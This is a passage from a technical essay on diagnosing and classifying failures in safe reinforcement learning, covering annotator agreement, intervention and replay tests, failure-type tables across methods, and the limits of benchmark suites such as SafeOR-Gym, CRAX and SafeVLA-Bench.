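| Projection failure | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Unexplained | 20% | 20% | 4% |

By chance alone, the engineers would agree on 40% of violations. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67, which means they achieved two thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

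Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. If each engineer labels 90% of violations "late multiplier" and 10% "projection failure", chance agreement is 82%, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. If violations can have several labels, the engineers can calculate kappa separately for each label, comparing whether each of them applied it to each violation.

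*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) checked its robot failure labels by having three reviewers independently label 30 failed episodes without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Hiding the version matters because a reviewer who expects one version to drop objects may see more drops in its episodes. The majority label matched the original on 27 of the 30 episodes. This 90% raw agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.86 if chance agreement were 30% and 0.67 if it were 70%. In *FailPoint-X*, one person did all the labelling, so its team could not estimate agreement.

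High agreement between annotators shows that the rules are clear, but the labels can still be wrong. If the rule is to attribute a violation to the multiplier whenever λ rises late, two engineers who follow it will agree even on runs where the multiplier did not cause the violation.

### Testing a cause by changing it

A signature shows that a violation resembles those a mechanism would produce. To test whether the mechanism caused it, the engineer changes only the suspected part and checks whether the violation goes away. *AutoCost* intervened in this way with negative limits.

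The change has to be specific. For the robot with worn tyres, halving its speed would prevent the contacts, but it would also prevent many contacts caused by a slow sensor or bad steering. Correcting the braking value in the filter is more specific, but it also makes the robot keep further from hazards and could hide an error in the distance sensor. The best test is to fit new tyres and change nothing else.

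*FARL* (2026), a system that automates the design of reinforcement learning training, requires each diagnosis to include a prediction of what a proposed change will improve. Before interpreting the outcome, it checks that the intended programs ran with the intended settings. Otherwise, a new multiplier setting that the software never applied would look like evidence that the multiplier was harmless.

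Changing several things at once can fix a system without identifying the cause of the failure. Bista gives an invented example in which a policy for routing internet traffic is too slow under heavy load, even with a safety filter. The recommended retraining strengthens the latency constraint and trains the critic on executed actions. The 95th-percentile latency falls from 24.6 to 18.7 milliseconds, and filter interventions fall from 38 to 9. Even if these results were real, they would not show which change caused the improvement.

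If a cause acts at a single step, the engineer can restore the simulator to the moment before the violation and replay it with one change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, prefers this to rerunning the whole task because a full rerun is resource-intensive and may diverge for unrelated reasons. *ACTER* (2024) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning by searching for a different sequence of actions that would have avoided a failure, with all random events held fixed. A gust of wind, for example, arrives at the same moment in both versions.

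If randomness is not held fixed, the test needs a control, because some failures disappear on a second attempt. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA* with language-model agents doing simulated office work. They restored failed runs to a chosen step, replaced one action and let the agent continue five times. As a control, they replayed the original action from the same point. When they replayed runs from randomly chosen steps without a correction, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded. The control also showed that one correction was harmful, because the agent failed all five attempts with it but succeeded in three with the original action.

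If 70 of 100 hazard contacts recur in an unchanged replay and 10 recur with a corrected filter, the correction prevented about 60. Without the unchanged replay as a control, it would seem to have prevented 90.

Canale and Soulis also scored 13 language models on repair, meaning how often their corrections worked, and on agreement, meaning how often they chose the step that most of the other models chose. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.43. The model that came first on agreement came eighth on repair, though the study was too small to separate the models' repair scores reliably. Even a successful repair may not identify the original cause, because a late correction can undo an early mistake.

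Replay cannot test a cause that builds up during training, such as a multiplier that updates slowly, so the engineer has to retrain with and without the change, using several seeds. An intermediate option is to switch off a component after training. *SafeExplorer* (2026) evaluated policies with their recovery controller disabled, and on the Ant robot only the policy trained with the paper's own method still worked. The other policies had depended on the controller, and scores measured with it switched on could not have shown this.

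Researchers can collect the results of such tests in a table. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does this for the training of a language-model agent and grades the evidence linking each symptom to its cause. One entry is graded only "moderate" because the test run ran out of memory, and another is "pending" because the run was paused. The grading is worth copying, but the table assumes that each symptom has one cause, which would not hold for the wheeled robot's longer stopping distance.

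### Mistakes on a balancing task

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) searched their logs for the cause of a small number of failures. Their main example is a version of CartPole, a standard test problem, in which a cart must move to a chosen position while balancing a pole. A mistake occurs when the cart leaves the track or the pole tilts more than about 23 degrees.

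Two policies share control of the cart. A goal policy learns to reach positions by trial and error. A safety policy, trained for two million steps and then frozen, takes over in dangerous states. Its critics estimate how many steps it would need to get the pole upright and nearly still, averaged over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. The safety policy takes control when this estimate exceeds 70 steps, or when the critics predict that the cart will come too close to a mistake. The goal policy regains control when the estimate for the action it proposes falls below 30 steps.

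Every mistake at these settings happened while the safety policy was in control, so the switch had detected the danger, but too late. This suggests that the threshold of 70 is too high. Another experiment seems to confirm it, since no run made any mistakes with both thresholds at 30, although the cart reached far fewer goals.

The critics' estimates suggested a different explanation, because in a typical failed episode they differed widely before the mistake. Critics trained on the same data from different random starts tend to give similar estimates for familiar states and different ones elsewhere, so Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues inferred that these states had been rare in the safety policy's pretraining. Lowering the threshold cannot show which explanation is correct, because an earlier switch keeps the cart out of the dangerous states. That helps whether the safety policy is unskilled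 there or no policy could have saved the pole.

A comparison at fixed thresholds is more informative. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pretrained four safety policies that differed only in their random seed, and used each in three exploration runs. Policy 3 led to no mistakes in any run, while policy 1 led to more than 25. The thresholds were therefore adequate for at least one well-trained policy. However, each safety policy has its own critics, which control the switch, so policy 1 may have balanced the pole badly or its critics may have underestimated the danger.

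A follow-up test could restore policy 1's failed episodes to the moment of the switch and let policy 3 take over. If policy 3 saved the pole, policy 1 lacked skill; if policy 3 also failed, the switch had probably come too late. The study did not include this test, and it left its proposed remedies (further training of the safety policy and a switch that responds to disagreement) for future work. Its published plot of disagreement covers one episode, and its 12 runs involve only four pretrained policies. For now, "late switch" is a sound label for the mechanism, and "unfamiliar states" is a plausible but untested label for the circumstance.

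### A diagnosis followed by a repair

In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) also tested their repairs. They studied ordinary reinforcement learning, without a cost limit, where the failure was a policy that doesn't learn.

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO) extends SAC with a learned model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward for an action. These synthetic experiences make up 95% of the data used to train the policy. MBPO does well on OpenAI Gym, a popular set of simulated control tasks. On seven of 15 tasks from another set, the DeepMind Control Suite, it did no better than a random policy, even though both sets use the same physics engine. The same researchers had earlier found that adding any synthetic data to SAC made it collapse on these tasks, which suggested that the learned model was the cause.

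A bad model produces a bad policy, which then collects bad data for the model, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil broke this loop by training the model on data from a successful SAC agent, releasing the data gradually as in normal training. They then compared Walker2d, where MBPO succeeds, with humanoid-stand, where it fails.

On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards near zero when the real rewards were much higher. It learned states and rewards together without putting them on a common scale. In a simplified loss that adds squared errors, a 10% error in a state variable of size 10 adds 1, while a 10% error in a reward of 0.5 adds only 0.0025, so training does little to correct the reward error. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled the outputs, the reward error nearly vanished, the critic's estimates rose and the policy began to improve.

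It was still worse than plain SAC. The model also reported much more uncertainty on humanoid-stand than on Walker2d. MBPO's model predicts the change from one state to the next, and predicting the next state directly reduced the uncertainty. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then tried all four combinations on the seven failed tasks:

| | Model predicts the change in state | Model predicts the next state |
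|---|---|---|
| Outputs not rescaled | Close to random | Close to random |
| Outputs rescaled | Modest improvement | Better than SAC on five of seven tasks |

An engineer who changed only the prediction target would have seen almost no benefit and wrongly concluded that the original target was harmless. When causes interact, engineers have to test combinations of changes as well as single ones. Ten suspected parts would have 1,024 combinations, so engineers still need the logs to choose which ones to try.

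Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two methods related to MBPO that discard synthetic data when the model is uncertain. Both failed on humanoid-stand with the original model and learned with the repaired one, which suggests that the failures came more from the model than from the choice of which data to keep. The repaired MBPO also matched the original on six Gym tasks.

The two remaining unsolved tasks use a one-legged robot called Hopper. Removing its contact sensor, whose signal jumps when the foot touches the ground, let the repaired method match SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop, so the hopper-hop failure stays in the unexplained class. The diagnosis is best supported for humanoid-stand, which is the source of the detailed measurements, some of them from single seeds. For the other four repaired tasks, the main evidence of the same causes is that the same repair worked.

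### Classifying failures by properties of the task

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil conclude that the field needs a taxonomy organised by properties such as state smoothness, reward scale and model capacity. They argue that failures hidden by a good average score usually come from a mismatch between the task and an assumption in the algorithm. Without a record of these mismatches, researchers may keep rediscovering the same fault under different names, and practitioners cannot tell when to trust a method.

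They model such a taxonomy on what researchers already know about TD3. It works well when rewards are frequent and fails when they are rare, unless it also relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever they ended up. A practitioner can check how frequent the rewards are before training, but can apply a label such as "late multiplier" only after something has gone wrong.

The paper's results support the three proposed properties unevenly. The scale problem has a tested fix, and the evidence for smoothness is the contact sensor, which explained one of two failures. The evidence on capacity is inconsistent. According to the main text, a larger model widened the lead over SAC on the four-legged robot tasks, but according to an appendix, it helped only on the humanoid tasks.

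In safe reinforcement learning, task properties that help predict a failure could include the slope of the reward-cost trade-off that Spoor and colleagues measured, how rare costs are, and whether they jump at the edge of a hazard. None of these would predict a failure alone. MBPO failed on humanoid-stand, but SAC learned it with the same rewards because SAC had no model that needed to predict them. Each entry in the taxonomy would therefore have to pair a property of the task with an assumption in the algorithm.

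## Comparing methods by failure type

Cause labels describe what went wrong with one method. To choose between methods, engineers can put the labels in a table with a row for each method and a column for each type of failure.

Suppose engineers train 100 policies for the Point robot with a multiplier method and 100 with a method that relies on a safety filter. They test every policy against a cost limit of 25, some of them in changed conditions, and 40 policies from each method fail. The engineers give each failure one main label, using a rule written beforehand, so that each method's counts add up to 40. A failure counts as distribution shift if it disappears when the engineers restore the training conditions. Otherwise, it counts as a projection failure if the filter had no solution or approved an unsafe action. Any other failure counts as a threshold miss.

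| Method | Threshold miss | Projection failure | Distribution shift | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 34 | 0 | 6 | 40 of 100 |
| Filter | 4 | 24 | 12 | 40 of 100 |

The methods are equally safe by the last column, but they would not be if the robots worked somewhere less like the training environment and shift failures doubled. The multiplier method would then fail in 34 + 0 + 12 = 46 runs out of 100, and the filter method in 4 + 24 + 24 = 52.

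Other changes would favour the filter. If w_T, w_P and w_S are the factors by which the three types change in use, the expected numbers of failures are

multiplier: 34w_T + 6w_S

filter: 4w_T + 24w_P + 12w_S

The two methods' totals are equal when 30w_T = 24w_P + 6w_S, which holds in the original test because all three factors are 1. If a better model of the robot halves the projection failures, the filter method drops to 28 failures and the multiplier method stays at 40. If training to a stricter limit halves the threshold misses, the multiplier method drops to 23 and the filter method only to 38. Reading along a row therefore shows which repair is worth making, and reading down a column shows which method a given change affects more.

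The calculation assumes that each factor is the same for both methods and that fixing one type of failure does not affect the others. It also assumes the labels are correct and ignores sampling error, which matters when the gap is only six runs.

### What mean reward and cost leave out

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests eight algorithms on industrial planning problems, such as scheduling a chemical plant or running a power grid. It reports the average reward and cost of the finished policies, as most papers do. It also plots how often each algorithm broke each constraint during training.

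In one task, the agent decides where to build generators in a five-region power system. The reward is minus the money spent on building. The agent incurs a cost if it puts more generators in a region than the rules allow or if a region runs short of electricity.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −313 | 0 | Few of either kind |
| SAC with a PID multiplier | −403 | 10,725 | Mostly too many generators |
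| DDPG-Lagrangian | −19 | 689,140 | Persistent shortages, and some excess generators |

The cost column is enough to rule out the last two algorithms, but an engineer trying to fix either one would also need the violations, which show that the two failed in nearly opposite ways. SAC with PID kept building past the limit, while DDPG-Lagrangian apparently saved money by building very little, which would explain both its high reward and its shortages.

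Counting each type of violation separately can also reveal that one has replaced another. In one raw-material blending task, a blender must not take in and release material in the same period. CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and a CRPO-type algorithm all reduced inventory violations to zero, but their violations of the blender rule rose and stayed high. The finished policies earned almost no reward and had a constraint cost of 190 to 200. An engineer who watched only the inventory constraint would have thought training was going well.

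Sometimes the counts help identify what to repair. On a maintenance-scheduling task with five constraints, P3O ended with an average cost of 752 against a budget of 25. By the end of training, it roughly matched the leading algorithms on four constraints, but it never learned to meet demand. An engineer could start with the demand part of the cost function and leave the maintenance rules unchanged.

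The counts do not identify the failure mechanism. They also come from training, while the averages come from finished policies, so the two cannot be combined into a cost for each failure type.

### Cells that cannot be filled

The multiplier method has a zero for projection failures because it has no projection step. It would have the same zero if it had failed in all 100 runs, so the zero is not evidence that the method performs well.

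This becomes a practical problem when someone improves a method by adding a component. Suppose engineers add a filter to the multiplier method and its failures fall from 40 to 25, of which 10 are projection failures. The method is safer, but its entry in the projection column has risen from 0 to 10, so a reader who preferred methods with more zeros would choose the old version.

Printing a dash in cells for impossible combinations avoids this. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in its tables for vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models are not safe reinforcement learning algorithms, but the same convention would also work for those algorithms. The benchmark checks recorded runs against eight safety rules and turns off any rule that doesn't make sense for a task. For example, it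 turns off the rule against tilting when a robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

Here are the shares of runs that broke each rule for two models, π0 and π0.5, on a set of simulated kitchen tasks:

| Rule | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No contact above 200 N | 51.7% | 33.7% |
| No contact above 200 N between arm and furniture | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| No carried object tilted more than 15° | 8.0% | 19.4% |
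| No contact between parts of the arm | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| No other object moved more than 5 mm | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| No contact above 200 N between held object and furniture | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| No joint torque above 87 N·m | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No held object slipping more than 2 cm | — | — |
| At least one rule broken | 55.9% | 48.8% |

The zeros for torque mean that the software checked the torque and never found it above the limit. The dashes for slipping mean that the rule was not in use on these tasks, so a zero would have falsely implied that both models were checked for slipping and passed.

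The percentages also do not add up to the last row. For π0 they sum to 94.3%, although only 55.9% of its runs broke any rule. One run can break several rules, and some of the rules overlap, so a hard collision between the arm and a cupboard breaks both of the first two. Fan and colleagues warn readers about this. In the invented table, the rows add up only because the engineers allowed one label per failure. If they allowed several, the table would need a separate column for the number of runs that failed at all.

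A count of zero can be nearly uninformative even when the failure was possible. In another task from Ramanujam and colleagues, a plant that makes liquid nitrogen, oxygen and argon must not overfill its tanks or fall short of daily demand. Early in training, every algorithm produced too much, so the tanks were too full for shortages to occur. Shortages appeared only after 150 to 160 rounds of training, mainly in CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and the CRPO-type algorithm, which had reduced overfilling the most. The other five had almost no shortages, which Ramanujam and colleagues attribute to excess stock rather than better control.

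### Outcomes that every method shares

The simplest way to avoid impossible cells is to compare families of methods only on failures that can happen to all of them. Any robot can enter a hazard, exceed its budget or fail to finish its task, whatever algorithm trained it.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, do this for tasks in which any cost at all is unacceptable. They use two measures:

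- Safety probability is the share of episodes with zero cost.
- Safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a cost counts as zero.

They tested eleven methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero. In the main table, one colour marks a negative safe reward, which means that the policy is of no use. Italics mark a safety probability below 50%. Grey marks a result that is dominated, meaning that another method does better on both measures. Counting the first two marks gives a small table of failure types:

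| Method | Tasks with negative safe reward | Tasks with safety probability below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 5 | 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 |
| CUP | 1 | 3 |
| SB-TRPO | 0 | 0 |

CPO tends to fail by being useless and CUP by being unsafe, though either method can fall in any cell of the table. The grey marks are useful because they don't depend on how much the reader values safety. For example, in the Point robot's harder goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a lower safe reward than SB-TRPO, the paper's own method (1.3 against 1.6), and a lower safety probability (47% against 68%), so on those averages there is no reason to prefer PPO-Lagrangian.

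The other two marks depend on the choice of cut-off. A policy passes the 50% test even if it incurs a cost in almost half its episodes, which is a low bar for a paper about hard constraints. With a cut-off of 70%, SB-TRPO would have two marks in the last column, for the goal tasks with the Point and Car robots, and CPO would still have none.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, use four classes that cover every run: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Their benchmark consists of household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a lid on a container before carrying it. After fine-tuning (further training on demonstrations of the tasks), π0 and π0.5 succeeded almost equally often, in 32.0% and 31.8% of runs. The four classes, worked out from the published rates and rounded, are:

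| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 27% | 5% | 49% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 30% | 2% | 53% | 16% |

π0 broke the safety rules in about six more runs per hundred. Roughly half of that difference is in runs that succeeded, which a test of success alone would have recorded as good results.

Each run belongs to exactly one of the four classes, so their rates sum to 100%, unlike the rates by rule in SafeVLA-Bench. The classes are less detailed, however, since a spilled drink and a toppled stack of plates go in the same one. A comparison across families can start with the four classes and then split the unsafe ones by rule.

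### Mechanisms within one family

Mechanism labels are still useful for comparing methods that share a mechanism. Engineers can compare two filters by how often each finds no safe action, or two trust-region methods by how much of its training each spends in recovery.

Wagner and colleagues compared three trust-region methods, CPO, C-TRPO and SB-TRPO, by measuring the angle between each update and the gradient of reward. A small step in the direction of the update raises reward if the angle is below 90° and lowers it if the angle is above 90°. CPO and its relative C-TRPO both take recovery steps, which ignore reward. If those steps are why CPO ends up safe but useless, its updates should seldom point in a direction that improves reward. On the Car robot's circle task, the angles were mostly around 90° or more for CPO and C-TRPO, and mostly between 60° and 70° for SB-TRPO.

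SB-TRPO has no recovery phase. At each update, it computes the largest reduction in predicted cost that the trust region allows, requires only a fixed share of that reduction (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. On the circle task, safe reward was 7.5 with SB-TRPO and 0.96 with CPO, and both had a safety probability of 99%.

Here the type of failure suggested a mechanism, a measurement supported that explanation, and the repair was based on it. On the Point robot's goal task, however, the repair raised safe reward from −1.3 to 1.6 but lowered safety probability from 86% to 68%. An owner who cannot accept any contact might still prefer the robot trained with CPO, or might switch the robot off, which would be safer than using either method and give a higher safe reward than CPO's −1.3.

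The multiplier methods failed differently under the same limit. Wagner and colleagues attribute these methods' results largely to the starting value of the multiplier λ, because λ cannot fall when the limit is zero and so stays too large if it starts too large. Retraining with several starting values would test this explanation, whereas comparing angles with the reward gradient would not.

### How often a mechanism was exercised

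Even within a family, the number of failures depends on how often the mechanism had work to do. Peng and colleagues deal with a similar problem, because a robot arm that never touches anything rarely breaks a rule. They call a run "engaged" once the arm touches an object that matters for the task, and split the violation rate into two factors:

violation rate = share of runs engaged × violation rate among engaged runs

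Before fine-tuning, π0.5 engaged in 41% of runs and broke the rules in 54% of those, for an overall violation rate of 22%. Afterwards, it engaged in 84% of runs and broke the rules in 21% of those, for an overall violation rate of 17.5%. The overall rate fell by about a fifth, but the rate among engaged runs fell by more than half.

Fine-tuning raised the overall violation rate of SmolVLA, a smaller model, from 16.8% to 37.3%, while lowering its rate among engaged runs. The model handled objects more carefully but also much more often, so the overall rate alone would wrongly suggest that the training data had made it careless.

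A filter's failure count also depends on how often the filter has to act and how often it fails when it does. Suppose one filter had to correct the robot in 96 of 100 runs and failed in 24 of those 96, while another, paired with a calmer policy, had to act in only 30 runs and failed in 12. The second has half as many projection failures, but it fails in 40% of the runs that need it, compared with 25% for the first. If those rates hold at a new site where both filters must act in every run, the second will fail more often.

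Counting only corrections would leave out the times when the filter should have acted but didn't, as happened on the robot with worn tyres. It is safer to count every run in which the robot came close enough to a hazard for the filter's decision to matter.

The rule that looks hardest to follow can change depending on whether violation rates are calculated over all runs or only those where the rule applies. Fan and colleagues tested nine models in simulated kitchens. About 16% of all runs broke the rule against tilting a carried object, while 40% broke the limit on contact force. But the tilt rule applied to only a third of the runs, and 46.9% of those broke it, so tilting is the bigger problem for a robot that will mostly carry drinks.

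Exposure may also explain why π0 broke the tilt rule less often than π0.5 (8.0% against 19.4%). π0 completed fewer tasks, so it may have carried objects less often and had fewer chances to tilt them. Comparing tilt rates only among runs in which each model picked something up would test this.

### Total harm and types of harm

A user might object that failure types don't matter. Someone who lives near a robot cares how much harm it does, and a broken leg is just as bad whether it results from a threshold miss or another type of failure. On this view, the user should choose the method that does less harm overall, and only researchers need to consider the types.

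The objection holds for tables that only count failures. In the invented example, suppose that a threshold miss does 2 units of harm on average, a projection failure 10 and a shift failure 5. The multiplier method's 40 failures do 34 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 98 units of harm, and the filter method's 40 failures do 4 × 2 + 24 × 10 + 12 × 5 = 308. Doubling the shift failures raises these totals to 128 and 368. A user who knew the harm would choose the multiplier method in both cases and would not need the columns.

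Published results show the same weakness in violation counts. On the liquid-gas task, CPO's training curves settled at about 9 overfilling violations and FOCOPS's at 16 or 17, but CPO's finished policy had a cost of 25,563, compared with 11,747 for FOCOPS. The cost depends on how much the tanks overflow, which a count ignores. CPO's cost also differed greatly between training and testing, so the size of the overflows may explain only part of the reversal.

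But harms of different kinds have no common unit in which to total them. Fan and colleagues try to provide a scale for severity. A violation scores 0 at the rule's threshold and 1 at twice the threshold or beyond, so a contact of 300 N scores 0.5 when the limit is 200 N. Each run receives the score of its worst violation. On this scale, an impact of 400 N and a cup tilted by 30° both score 1, though Fan and colleagues say that equal scores do not mean equal harm. A household with small children would weigh the impact far more heavily, and it needs the violations listed by type to apply its own weights.

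Severity and frequency can also rank models differently. In the kitchen tests, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of the nine models, at 12.3% of runs, but the highest average severity, at 0.318. π0.5 had more unsafe successes, at 19.8%, but a lower average severity, at 0.195. This is partly because average severity also includes failed runs, and most of π0's unsafe runs were failures.

Combining safety and reward in one score can hide large safety violations. Ramanujam and colleagues argue against relying on a single score, so they try 101 weightings of reward against cost for each task and name as best the algorithm that wins under the most weightings. On the maintenance task, this procedure picked SAC-Lagrangian and its PID version, which had a cost of 11,461 against a budget of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget, with a cost of 19.85. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that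 scaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 made the excess look no larger than a moderate gain in reward. The separate counts show that the winners had among the worst records for unmet demand. A plant that supplies little scores well on this task because the reward is minus the money spent on production and purchases.

A failure total measured in a test describes only the conditions of that test. The total is enough if the robot will work in the same conditions and nobody intends to modify the robot. Otherwise, the user has to predict how the total will change, which requires knowing which failures the new conditions or the modification will affect.

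When every method shares a type of failure, a different method won't help. In one of the kitchen tasks, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke at least one rule. Fan and colleagues say this suggests the task itself is the cause, although it doesn't prove that the violation is unavoidable. It makes sense to examine the task and its rules before retraining a model.

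Fan and colleagues also used their safety verdicts to make π0.5 safer on a set of tabletop tasks. From 1,600 runs, they formed 607 pairs in which both runs started from the same position and succeeded but differed in safety, and they trained the model to prefer the safer run. Averaged over three training seeds, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A success score could not have guided this training, because it was the same for both runs in a pair. The training used only whether a run was safe, not which rule it broke. Testing whether the type of violation adds useful information would require a second experiment, with pairs chosen to target the most common violation.

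## Limits of a taxonomy built on one benchmark suite

A fixed benchmark suite makes failure counts comparable. When two methods are tested on the same tasks with the same cost function and limit, a difference between their counts can't come from one having an easier test. Other researchers can also rerun the tests with the same seeds and apply the labelling rules to their own logs.

Some suites include tasks for which the best possible result is known. Most tasks in SafeOR-Gym, the suite of industrial planning problems, involve no chance, so Ramanujam and colleagues could use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to calculate the highest reward possible without breaking a constraint. An agent's reward may be low because it learned badly or because the constraints rule out a high one, and comparing it with the optimum helps tell which. In three of the eight tasks discussed in the main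 paper, no algorithm came within 35% of the optimum while keeping its cost below 25, although the optimum itself broke no constraints.

These advantages depend on keeping the tasks, code and limits the same. A taxonomy built this way may describe the suite better than it describes the methods.

### Failures that the tasks cannot produce

A taxonomy drawn from test logs can contain only failures that the tasks allow, and suites differ a great deal in what they allow:

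| Suite | Tasks | What incurs a cost | Failures that the other two leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Robot navigation and locomotion, for one agent or several | Mainly hazards and speeding | Those that involve several agents |
| CRAX | Robot navigation, locomotion and reaching | Hazards, speeding, standing too tall, leaving the permitted area, touching the ground with the wrong limb | A robot puts down a leg that it has to keep raised |
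| SafeOR-Gym | Running power grids, chemical plants and supply chains | Breaking limits on stock, equipment, transmission or product quality | An on/off decision makes a later schedule impossible |

The kind of task also affects which failure mechanisms appear. Driving slightly faster usually changes a robot's cost only slightly, but in a scheduling task, a small change to the action can start a different sequence of jobs and make the cost jump. Ramanujam and colleagues blame such jumps for unstable updates and noisy multipliers in their hardest tasks. An engineer whose taxonomy came from robot tasks would see the cost swinging around its limit and probably label the run "late multiplier", but a faster multiplier would not remove the jumps.

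Settings within a suite also matter. On two of the eight tasks at CRAX's easiest level, none of the four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded the cost limit at any point in training. The final policy of plain PPO, which ignores cost, was also within the limit on both tasks, so the constrained methods' zero threshold misses there can't be credited to their constraints. Plain SAC exceeded the limit on one of the two, so the zeros depend on the algorithm as well as the task.

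Raising the difficulty changed which method looked safest. The PID version of PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on all eight tasks at the easiest level but on only four at the next, while the standard version went from seven to eight. Changing the sensors had an even larger effect. On five of the eight tasks, no method, including plain PPO, learned a useful policy from camera images.

Sometimes the code seems to rule out a failure that the documentation lists. In one of SafeOR-Gym's chemical scheduling tasks, the agent incurs a cost for running a job without the necessary equipment. But according to the published formulas, the environment cancels any job whose equipment is missing before it checks for this violation. If equipment comes in whole units, the cost is always zero, and every algorithm would appear to use equipment perfectly in a table of failures by type. The cancelled jobs appear under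 another heading, as a penalty on the difference between the proposed and executed actions.

Engineers can look for such gaps by training an agent that is rewarded for incurring cost. If even that agent never produces a certain failure, they have good reason to suspect that the task doesn't allow it, and can check the code before replacing the zero with a dash. They then need a different kind of task to study that failure, since more layouts of the same kind won't produce it either.

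### How much a zero can hide

Even when a failure is possible, not observing it is weak evidence that a method avoids it. If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance that 40 independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)^40. This chance is 5% when p is about 7.2%, so a method with no failures in 40 runs may still have a failure rate of around 7%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as 3/n for n runs, which gives 7.5% here.

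Benchmark runs are seldom independent, though. Forty runs often means five seeds on each of eight tasks. Seeds on the same task share its cost function, limit and rules for generating layouts, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of runs:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of seeds per task and ρ is the correlation between two seeds on the same task.

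| Correlation ρ | Effective number of runs | Highest failure rate compatible with zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 20% |
| 1 | 8 | 31% |

More seeds cannot improve the last row, because if seeds on the same task always agree, even a thousand seeds per task provide only eight independent observations, one per task.

Even the 31% figure is justified only if the eight tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the robot will face. Benchmark designers choose tasks for other reasons. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, made the easiest level of CRAX simple enough for most existing methods to learn a reasonable policy. The insulin policies that met the standard on their training patient but missed it on unseen patients had, in effect, passed a test with one task.

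### Categories drawn from the test tasks

Suppose engineers study a multiplier method's logs on eight navigation tasks, sort its failures into five types and find a repair for each. They then rank several methods on the same eight tasks by how often each type occurs. The ranking favours the multiplier method because its developers have already repaired those types of failure. The categories also fit that method best, so a filter's failures may all end up under "other", and readers would learn little about them.

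Part of the advantage can be luck. Suppose the developers try 20 equally good settings, and each setting's measured failure rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On average, the setting with the lowest measured rate will look about 7.5 points better than it is. A rival method run once with its default settings has no such bias in its favor.

Tuning can also bring real gains, though these may be specific to one task. On CRAX's Point Push task, Tomilin and colleagues lowered a general PPO setting, which limits how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS. The ranking on that task therefore depended on a setting not directly related to safety.

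Results from one suite can be a poor guide to another. P3O earned the highest reward within the limit in 8 of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method. In Ramanujam and colleagues' tests on SafeOR-Gym, P3O was best on none of eight tasks, while TRPO-Lagrangian was best on three. The two papers define "best" differently, and CRAX's main comparison left out TRPO-Lagrangian, so the results don't conflict. But someone who chose P3O for a chemical plant because it did well on simulated robots would probably have chosen badly. Even on Safety-Gymnasium alone, rankings changed with the cost limit.

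The standard protection in machine learning is to hold some data back. Engineers divide the tasks before they start and use one part to write the categories and labelling rules and to tune the methods. They then freeze the categories, rules and methods and count failures on the other part. If they adjust a rule after seeing those results, the tasks in that part no longer count as held out.

The share of unexplained failures on held-out tasks shows how well the categories transfer. If the rules leave 10% of failures unexplained on the development tasks but 45% on the held-out ones, the categories mostly describe the development tasks.

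Held-out tasks should differ in more than layout from the tasks used to build the taxonomy. CRAX's navigation and speed-limit tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium, so they would be a lenient test of a taxonomy built on that suite. The four task families that Tomilin and colleagues added would be a better test, and SafeOR-Gym would be a harder one still.

A drawback of fixing the categories is that the engineers can't add a column to the comparison for a new type of failure found in the held-out runs. They have to leave it among the unexplained failures, describe it in the text and add it to the list for the next comparison.

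### Two robots called Hopper

Tasks that look the same can also produce different failures. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The DeepMind version has an extra joint and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It also runs for 1,000 steps even if the robot falls over, whereas the Gym version ends the episode.

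Voelcker and colleagues trained three reward-maximizing algorithms, SAC, MBPO and ALM, with 30 seeds each. MBPO and ALM both learn a model of the environment. On the Gym version, they did at least as well as SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward, a failure that moderate tuning did not fix.

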